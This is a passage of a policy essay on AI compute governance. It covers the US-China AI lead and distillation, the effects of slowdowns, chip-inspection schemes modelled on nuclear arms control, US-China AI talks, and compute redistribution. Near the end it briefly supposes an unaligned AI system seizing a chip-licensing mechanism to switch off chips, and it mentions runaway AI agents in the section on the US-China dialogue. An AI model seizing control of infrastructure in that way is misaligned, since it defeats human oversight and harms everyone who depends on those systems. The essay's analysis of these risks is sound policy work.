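3. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, based partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.
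4. Followers benefit from more than distillation. They can use methods that others have already proved, buy training data for much less a few months later, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to *drafting*, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another, and suspects that it's worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary widely. Several reports give similar figures but aren't independent confirmation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, or 13 months on compute alone, and cites IFP for the effect of distillation. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cited an estimate by Saif Khan, who has also written for IFP, of a three-to-six-month gap that could almost double without distillation. In November,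 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and American companies tightened their defences against copying.

### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One limits what companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the US would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

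By IFP's figures, 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth about three months. American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and six and a half if they gave up three-quarters. After that they would advance at their old speed, provided that their remaining compute kept growing as before. The lead could therefore survive a one-off cut, but halving compute would gain only about three months for safety work. To hold the frontier at half speed, the government would have to keep tightening the limit, and the lead would shrink as the table shows.

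The other kind is a delay in release, where companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for, say, six extra months of testing. Chinese developers then have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. But it wouldn't slow how fast capabilities grow inside the companies, so it helps testing and society's defences more than it helps alignment research that has to keep up with the newest models.

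ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain. But ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone, while MIRI wants an agreement that covers every country. They differ mainly in how much time they want, since six months would be little help with a halt that might have to last decades.

Six months may be a slightly low estimate for a complete stop. A Chinese company could go on copying finished American models, but the closer it came to matching them, the less it could learn from them. By ChinaTalk's figures, it would need about 13 months if it had to do all the work itself, so it would probably catch up in six to 13 months, and the gain would be far short of decades.

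### Cutting off the follower

Amodei wants to stop distillation as well as chip sales. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic's new defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue and have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though the company doubts the reduction will last.

Stopping distillation clearly helps national power because it widens the gap. Its benefit for caution is much less clear. If the defences work and the lead grows to 13 months, Chinese developers would be relying on their own research, so an American slowdown would no longer slow them. If the leader dropped to half speed, a follower at full speed would catch up in 26 months, and the leader would have gained 13 months. With a seven-month lead and a follower that still copied and therefore slowed to three-quarters speed, the gain was 14 months. The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, but the example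 shows that a smaller lead over a dependent rival can give the leader as much time as a larger lead over an independent one.

Some Chinese companies are already trying to become less dependent on other companies' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying could keep narrowing the gap with the leading companies but would make it hard to overtake them. He reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House.

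### Would the leader give up its lead?

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he still worried about racing and saw no conflict between that and export controls. If the two countries were evenly matched, he argued, nothing would stop either from pressing on. But a leader with room to slow down may not want to. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A government that believes this will hardly give up seven months for safety testing. (Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which 80,000 Hours finds hard to square with his concern about the race.)

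In January Amodei said the United States couldn't slow down, but by the autumn he was proposing speed limits. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is the company's own account, and its restraint doesn't commit competitors to do the same.

Gaining a lead may also add to the danger. Amodei says a company has more influence over others' safety practices when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers this a bad trade, because he thinks that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate and that a company can set an example from second place.

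### How far ahead is far enough?

In Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks the obstacle to a slowdown is psychological, since people who fear losing to China keep finding new reasons to think it is catching up. One reason is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though extra power doesn't make up for Chinese developers' shortage of advanced chips and memory. Another is talent, though of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The slowdown will never start if each new worry makes officials want a larger lead.

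A government could protect itself against this by choosing thresholds in advance. It might slow development when the gap exceeds nine months, for example, and speed up again if it falls below three. It would have to measure the gap well, which is difficult. Recent estimates range from three to nine months. A leader determined to stay at least three months ahead could give up six months of its lead if the highest estimate is right, but would have no room to slow down if the lowest is.

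Release delays would make the measurement less accurate. If American companies held models back for six extra months and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a comparison of release dates would put China one month behind instead of seven. The American companies' private models would be as far ahead as before, but officials who watched only public releases might think the lead had nearly disappeared and call off the slowdown.

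### What denial costs

Denying Chinese developers American chips gives them a reason to use Chinese ones. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's AI chips and adapting its software to them. Each company that does this gives Huawei revenue and practice, and weakens American controls in the long run. But selling American chips to China might not prevent this shift. When the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry.

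China's chip industry is still far behind. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that Huawei could fit only about 16% of this year's AI chips with Chinese-made memory. Astral Codex Ten says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Denying China chips is therefore a better way to support a slowdown of a year or two than one of decades, because China may no longer need American chips by then.

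Denying rivals chips may also make them race harder. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks the more they mind losing to each other. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players weigh the advantage of winning against the harm of losing control. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. That outcome ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The article criticizes Amodei's essay for having three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Denying chips can still slow a laggard that wants to sprint, but if it sprints anyway, the leader gains less. If a leader seven months ahead slowed to half speed, a laggard that sped up by a quarter would catch up in about nine months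 instead of 14, and the leader would have gained less than five months.

Chinese officials and commentators have treated calls for a slowdown as part of the same policy as the chip controls. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run *Global Times* quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a *Global Times* passage accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

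These critics have an interest in getting the chips, and they treated an executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had rejected the slowdown. But Xiang describes Amodei's position accurately. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but acknowledges that the study didn't cover political leaders.

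The distrust hasn't prevented all cooperation. Later that September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree to slow down. Fist and colleagues argue that a larger lead would strengthen the American position in such negotiations. That could be true if the United States were prepared to offer something in return, such as access to chips. Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out the most obvious offer.

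A large enough lead might even provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning, a country that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they would probably threaten or carry out sabotage, for example by cyberattack. The threat alone might be enough to deter a bid for dominance.

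In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This prediction could be wrong, since a government might not notice the danger in time or might fear retaliation too much to act. But if it is even partly right, Amodei's advice to make the lead "as large as possible" is risky, because past some point a bigger lead makes an attack more likely. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A front-runner that slowed down would give its rivals less reason to attack, but only if they could see that it had slowed.

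## Can oversight of chips make mutual restraint checkable?

In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. Fear of this "missile gap" helped justify a large American build-up. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few of these missiles, and that the United States was ahead.

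A government that can't see a rival's AI programme may make the same mistake. Letting each side see that the other is holding back is therefore an aim in its own right, usually called assurance. It requires only that each side can find out roughly what the other is doing with its chips, not that anyone has fewer of them.

### When checking helps

Suppose a government prefers mutual restraint to racing, but fears being the only one to hold back. If its rival holds back, holding back is 3 points better for it than racing. If its rival secretly races, holding back is 10 points worse than racing. If *q* is the probability that the rival is secretly racing, the government should hold back when 3(1 − *q*) is greater than 10*q*, which is when *q* is below about 23%.

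If the government puts *q* at 40%, it will race. Now suppose that inspectors look for a secret project and find nothing. If they never raise false alarms and would have caught a real project with probability *d*, the government's suspicion falls to:

0.4(1 − d) / (0.4(1 − d) + 0.6)

With *d* at 80%, that is about 12%, so the government can hold back. Any *d* above 55% would be enough. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect and still prevent a race that neither side wants. But they do nothing to restrain a government that would rather race even if its rival held back. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, applies this caveat to its whole analysis of AI verification.

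### Warning agreements and caps

MIRI's proposed agreement would cap the size of training runs. A warning agreement would instead let each country train whatever it likes, as long as it tells the other in advance. A War on the Rocks article describes a demanding version between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that show signs of any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if they didn't match.

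Two rival countries can more easily agree to warn each other about training runs than to accept a cap, because neither has to give up a model it wants. A country that hears about a rival's training run at the start may have several months to prepare for the result. However, each country has to care more about avoiding surprise than about causing it. If the leader thinks that even a small lead could bring lasting dominance, a warning agreement takes away part of what it hopes to gain, and only the laggard has a reason to sign.

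Information can also make a race worse, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in a formal model of competition between states. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows one way this can happen. Two bitter rivals with capabilities between 0 and 1 run a 50% risk of disaster if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both know both teams' exact capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the laggard could overtake it by taking slightly more risk. The risk of disaster is then 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

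A warning that shows two countries are nearly level might therefore make both more reckless. A cap carries less of this risk because it limits how they can respond.

### What nuclear inspectors have learned

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, monitor the sites and follow up tips from intelligence agencies about undeclared sites. Under the stricter treaties that limited American and Soviet weapons, each side declared how many it had and where they were, and the other side checked this with satellites and site visits. For test bans, a network of about 300 stations detects the sound waves and particles that nuclear explosions produce.

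The strongest system of each kind has no known major failure. This record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include a perfectly hidden violation. Weaker systems did fail. Early non-proliferation inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite them. Governments then greatly strengthened the system.

Baker applies these lessons to agreements on large-scale training, in which mechanisms built into AI chips would record how owners use the chips. Inspectors would confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. He estimates that methods adapted from nuclear inspections could provide at least three layers of defence, aimed at detecting attempts to divert chips to undeclared places, to house them there, or to tamper with chips at known sites. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching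 a given attempt, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. That figure would be lower if one trick, such as bribing a record-keeper, could defeat several layers.

Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. But his optimism depends on engineers developing chip checks that are secure and affordable and that protect private data. Governments would also have to set up a limited system that they can expand quickly later, just as all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

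The first of these preparations is far from complete. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for checking treaties are also the least mature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The proposals concentrate on stopping abuse at known sites and pay less attention to chips that escape the system or were never in it. This is close to the mistake that nuclear inspectors made before Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered.

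### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest part to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track them today with high confidence, because few companies make the essential components. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

Inspectors could compare these companies' records. For example, if the memory makers have delivered enough memory for 10 million chips but the packaging plants declare only 9.8 million, someone has to account for the other 200,000. That is only 2% of the total, but about twice the number of chips that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-6 Astra, so the accounts would have to be very accurate. But counting chips is easier than measuring powders and liquids, as nuclear inspectors have to do.

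Checking mutual restraint through chips requires access more than new technology. China would have to admit inspectors to the factories it is building to make replacements for American chips, and the United States and its allies would have to do the same at their own factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently impractical because it would be too large and complex.

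### Finding the chips that already exist

Chips that already exist are harder to track than new ones. Epoch AI has used public records to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. But it has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments could do better with spies, electricity records and their own satellites. Even so, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

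Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size could do the following:

| Training run | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a low estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 4 years |

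Today's methods could therefore support an agreement that caps frontier runs or only requires a warning about them. They are much less suitable for a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, which a hidden site could exceed within weeks. A cheater might also link several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail.

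Inspectors may only have to find all existing chips once, when the agreement begins, if they track every chip made afterwards. Location software could help keep their list of chips accurate. Nvidia's version is already in use, but the Chinese government would hardly trust readings from an American company's software, and the US government wouldn't trust Huawei's.

### Telling training from inference

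Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The available methods differ widely in readiness:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether declared machines are in place, and whether idle ones are really switched off | Possible now, if the host agrees |
| Power measurements | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Possible now, but can't alone tell AI training from a climate simulation |
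| Repeating parts of a declared run | Whether the developer trained the model as it claimed | Possible in principle where inspectors can see the data and weights; doing it without seeing them is research |
| Meters on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a run followed the rules, without revealing its contents | Research |

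An inspector can check a training run by repeating only part of it. The developer could save the weights at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches. The inspector would choose some stretches at random, repeat each from the weights saved at its start, and see whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 would expose at least one false one about 95% of the time and use 6% of the original compute. This confirms the run that the developer declared, but it can't rule out another run on other chips.

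Meters would measure everything a chip does. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, using less than 1% of its area. Each block stops the chip from working once the authorised allowance is used up. The other puts a guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all data going in and out. The sealed case is easier to protect, but the whole system depends on it, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

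Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. A project that started in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari suggests requiring only that tampering leave evidence, not that it be impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

Until the meters exist, the most dependable check is the crudest one, shutting a site down. If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, its operator can cut the power and let them confirm that it stays off. This would suit a pause better than a warning agreement, because members of a warning agreement expect to keep using their chips.

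### Certainty against secrecy

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors, and each visit would also give them a chance to spy.

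War on the Rocks points out that the two numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked their sites at random would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 55% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious sites, but even seven visits could have left considerable doubt.

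The talks on a complete ban failed, partly for other reasons. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks, and both countries kept testing underground for decades. Negotiators on AI could similarly cover only training runs that are easy to see from outside. That would be better than nothing, but it would push dangerous work into smaller or better-hidden sites.

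The conflict between certainty and secrecy is worse for AI than it was for missiles. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has little civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn a company's commercial secrets. Data centres are somewhere in between. They are easy to spot, but the same chips may run a chatbot and work for an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who looked closely enough to be sure what the chips were doing might also learn which sites the military uses, how fast the country could gather its computing power in a crisis, and how its best company trains models.

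One solution is for the equipment to report only whether a site has kept the rules. War on the Rocks also proposes letting the inspected country verify what information leaves the building. But an inspector who receives only a "yes" has to trust the device that sent it, and it is still a conjecture that such a device could withstand tampering by a determined government. Even simple answers reveal something if there are enough of them. Their timing could show how often a company starts new experiments and, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might reveal when the next model is due. A rival could also store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI. Progress in AI therefore makes cheating easier to detect but also gives honest countries more reason to keep inspectors out.

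Baker is more optimistic. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which seems more sensitive than the location of a data centre. This is a good answer to worries about revealing location, but it is less convincing about revealing the work inside, because a training method is easy to copy, while knowing where a missile is doesn't help anyone build one.

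### What chip checks cannot see

Chip checks measure only how many operations a country performs. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, so they would gradually weaken both caps and warning thresholds. Much of the research behind these algorithms needs so few chips that Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that could do it.

Some proposals would therefore restrict the research itself, and Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers comply. Most of them watch people and organisations instead of chips:

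- Whistleblowers could receive money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.
- AI tools could read a company's code and report only signs of forbidden work, so that inspectors wouldn't have to see the rest.
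- An international judge could authorise searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to demand inspections of any site in another member country, but none has ever used it.

Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so the number to watch is manageable. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement in methods that now takes one year would take ten years at the top of that range. Methods would then improve by about 26% a year, well below the 58% that a ten-year pause could withstand.

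That estimate is speculative, as Scher acknowledges, and a tenth of the researchers might make much more than a tenth of the progress if they chose the best ideas. AI systems may also take over the research. Governments could monitor an AI researcher more closely than a human one without violating anyone's privacy, but an AI researcher would be much easier to copy and hide. Even the methods for monitoring human researchers are intrusive, and a country that hesitates to let inspectors count its chips is unlikely to welcome them into its laboratories.

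### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held the first round of a new official dialogue on AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced further talks and a communication channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Neither government mentioned chip inspections or limits on training.

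A US-China hotline could provide a little assurance after something has gone wrong. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would give them a way to begin that conversation, but they would still have to decide what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary from 玉渊谭天, also lists as unsettled how quickly a country must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't.

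Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Chip inspections would be little help with monitoring, since they can't show whether an officer approved an attack.

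The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Even so, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and that China objected to the new American limits on renting chips.

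The two governments had scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. By then they had announced a channel without published rules, an unwritten understanding about military AI and a promise of guardrails. None of these lets either country check what the other is training. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

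## Who should get the computing power, and who should decide?

A government that can track AI chips and license their sale can also influence who gets them. The United States has mainly used this power to keep chips from rivals, which Sastry and colleagues call negative redistribution. Positive redistribution gives computing power to those who would otherwise lack it, such as safety researchers, universities or developers in poorer countries.

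AI chips are scarce, and universities and charities that bid for them often lose to large companies. Although many economists think cash usually helps people more than goods do, a government grant of computing time spares these groups the bidding and lets the government specify what the time is for.

### Defence and safety first

*Differential technological development* is the principle that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies appear, so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues take it from a 2022 paper by Sandbrink and others and apply it to compute. The principle covers defences, such as software that patches security flaws. It also covers safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. A safety technology could be a test that detects when a model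 is lying. A substitute could be a specialised medical model that hospitals use instead of a general one that could also help design a pathogen.

The order matters because any fixed capability eventually needs so little compute that computers too small and numerous to oversee can provide it. The large clusters that governments can oversee will still be far more powerful, so defenders could use them to prepare. By the delay formula, a defender with 1,000 times an attacker's compute reaches a given capability about three years sooner if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about six years sooner if it triples each year. The head start is much shorter if the attacker can download a suitable model.

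Anthropic's Project Glasswing already prioritises defenders on a small scale, giving about 50 organisations access to a model rather than to chips. In an essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies can't yet defend themselves well.

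Governments could pay for the computing power that runs defensive AI for these organisations. They could also require anyone who develops a defensive tool with subsidised computing power to publish it. Publishing makes sense for a tool that repairs flaws, but publishing a tool that only finds them would also help attackers.

Free computing power doesn't guarantee useful or safe work. Recipients need skilled staff to use it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that poorly supervised science funding has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research. For example, a laboratory that gets chips to design vaccines against engineered viruses may have to predict how someone would engineer those viruses.

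### Universities and poorer countries

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio report in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024) that companies led 32 of the 35 most significant advances in machine learning in 2022. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because outsiders need computing power to check what companies claim about their models. Companies also tend to neglect research that would benefit many people but earn little money.

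The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which began as a pilot programme, gives researchers access to publicly owned computing power. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests using that power for work on climate change, farming, clean energy, public health and education, or on defences against the misuse of AI.

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company had to reserve 5% of its 20,000 chips for universities. Those 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about nine days. They would need about 40 years to match the low estimate of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. The universities could study existing models and train small ones, but they couldn't train frontier models. The reserved chips would rent for about $49 million a year at $5.60 per chip per hour, an estimate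 of Amazon's long-term rental price in 2023.

Poorer countries have even less access. The major cloud companies are based in rich countries and put the vast majority of their AI data centres there. Bernabei and colleagues report that many developing countries want to coordinate computing power so that their technology industries can still progress, and that a United Nations advisory body has endorsed "federated access".

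Sending chips to poorer countries may achieve little if they lack the electricity, water and specialists that a large data centre needs. Sastry and colleagues propose technical and financial help, and data centres that several countries build together. These projects would take years. In the meantime, rich countries could reserve part of their existing computing capacity and rent it at a discount to developers in poorer countries. Somebody would have to check that the discounts didn't go to subsidiaries of rich companies.

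Wider access can conflict with efforts to stop smuggling. Officials prefer to send chips to countries that can inspect data centres and enforce the rules, and those countries are usually richer. Renting out chips remotely avoids some of this conflict because the chips stay where inspectors can see them, but it leaves the renters dependent on a host country that can cut them off.

### Preventing anyone from becoming too powerful

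Someone who seizes control of a country needs many people to obey, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. Their refusal would matter much less if AI systems did most of the work of the police and the civil service and obeyed one leader. How much work these systems could do would depend partly on how many chips the leader controlled. A company with most of the world's computing power might also gain influence over governments.

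Public research programmes are far too small to balance such power. Governments would have to spend roughly $50 billion a year, at the 2023 rental price, to give universities 5% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about a million chips. A government could instead cap the share of chips that any one company may own or rent. Capping the government's own share would be harder, because the government would have to enforce the cap on itself.

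Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Governments would have to centralise control over AI to protect people from an uncontrollable superintelligence. But protecting people from others who use AI for their own ends would require preventing concentrations of power, which often means making capable AI more widely available.

Restricting the number of developers also makes many products depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model affects every product that relies on it. Computer worms exploited this kind of dependence in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. But if each developer adds a chance of losing control of a system, having more developers is dangerous too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement over which danger is greater.

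### A joint international project

Some researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, where countries share equipment that many of them couldn't afford alone. Rivals sometimes join such projects. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, include the United States, China and Russia. For AI, members would pay for a large computing cluster, which Sastry and colleagues think could serve different purposes:

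| Version | What it would do | Aim it would mainly serve |
|---|---|---|
| General facility | Provide computing power for large research projects | Wider access |
| Frontier AI | Train the most capable models safely and share the benefits | Preventing one company or country from dominating |
| AI for good | Work on problems such as clean energy and medicine | Public research and development |
| AI safety | Learn how to understand and control AI systems | Defence and safety first |

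The frontier version could let customers in every member country use its models over a network, and it could publish a model's weights once the risks seemed low enough. If one member raised a serious safety concern, the project could stop before its next step. Securing one project might be more efficient than securing many, although separate teams trying different safety methods might discover better ones.

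Rivals could build trust by taking turns increasing their contributions. If a country with a million AI chips committed 600,000 to the joint cluster, it would have at most 400,000 left for a secret project. To be reassured, the others would still have to count the country's chips to confirm that it had only a million.

There is no agreement on how to govern such an institution. Sastry and colleagues warn that it could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could gain control of it. It could also take a long time to set up. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear materials in 1946, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not have a working treaty until about 11 years later.

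### Control of chips is itself power

The power to direct chips towards good purposes can also be used for bad ones. A chip registry would reveal little about anyone's private life. But officials investigating a possible breach would soon want to know what the chips were doing, and might make cloud companies report on their customers. Those reports could reveal that a newspaper was analysing leaked documents or that an opposition party was planning a campaign. Competitors might also want the reports, because knowing how much compute a developer uses would help them estimate the cost of catching up.

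Licences and compute reserves also let officials favour some companies over others. An official who decides which company waits six months for its chips can reward supporters and punish critics, then claim safety was the reason. Heim and colleagues warn that companies may try to capture the regulator and that officials may become corrupt.

Rules made in good faith can also help established companies. A limit on chip production would raise the value of the chips companies already have, and compliance costs would burden a start-up more than a large cloud company. France's AI commission made a similar complaint about countries, saying that the 2023 US reporting order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere.

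The worst case is that someone uses these controls to take or keep power. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would run at full speed only while they held a valid digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. During a disputed election, a government could refuse to renew its opponents' licences while its own AI systems kept working. A hacker or an unaligned AI system that took over the licensing mechanism could also switch off large numbers of chips.

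Existing law might already allow the US government something close to a monopoly on frontier AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the government took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. By claiming the necessary chips, the government might effectively ban anyone else from training frontier models, without nationalising any company. Experts dispute whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

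If chips were left unregulated, a few companies would still have power over who gets to use them, because they already make most AI chips and rent most of them out. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that companies renting out compute were using their position for political ends, but thought they might in future. Oversight could make these companies more accountable, or give a government control over them.

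### The case for narrow aims

A government could reduce these dangers by restricting chips only to prevent direct harm. If it denied chips to a hacking group, it could say in advance what would count as success, and lift the restriction once the police had arrested the group's members. But if it restricted chips to make AI "safer" or "slower", it could always decide that AI wasn't yet safe or slow enough to lift the restriction.

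In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of more forceful intervention where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or prevent AI researchers from moving between countries? Kapoor and Narayanan expect supporters who can't answer to demand more intervention as AI improves. Other technologies with similar risks will follow, so special powers over AI could become permanent.

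They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it:

- acts on harm that people predict but haven't yet seen;
- restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal processes of government.

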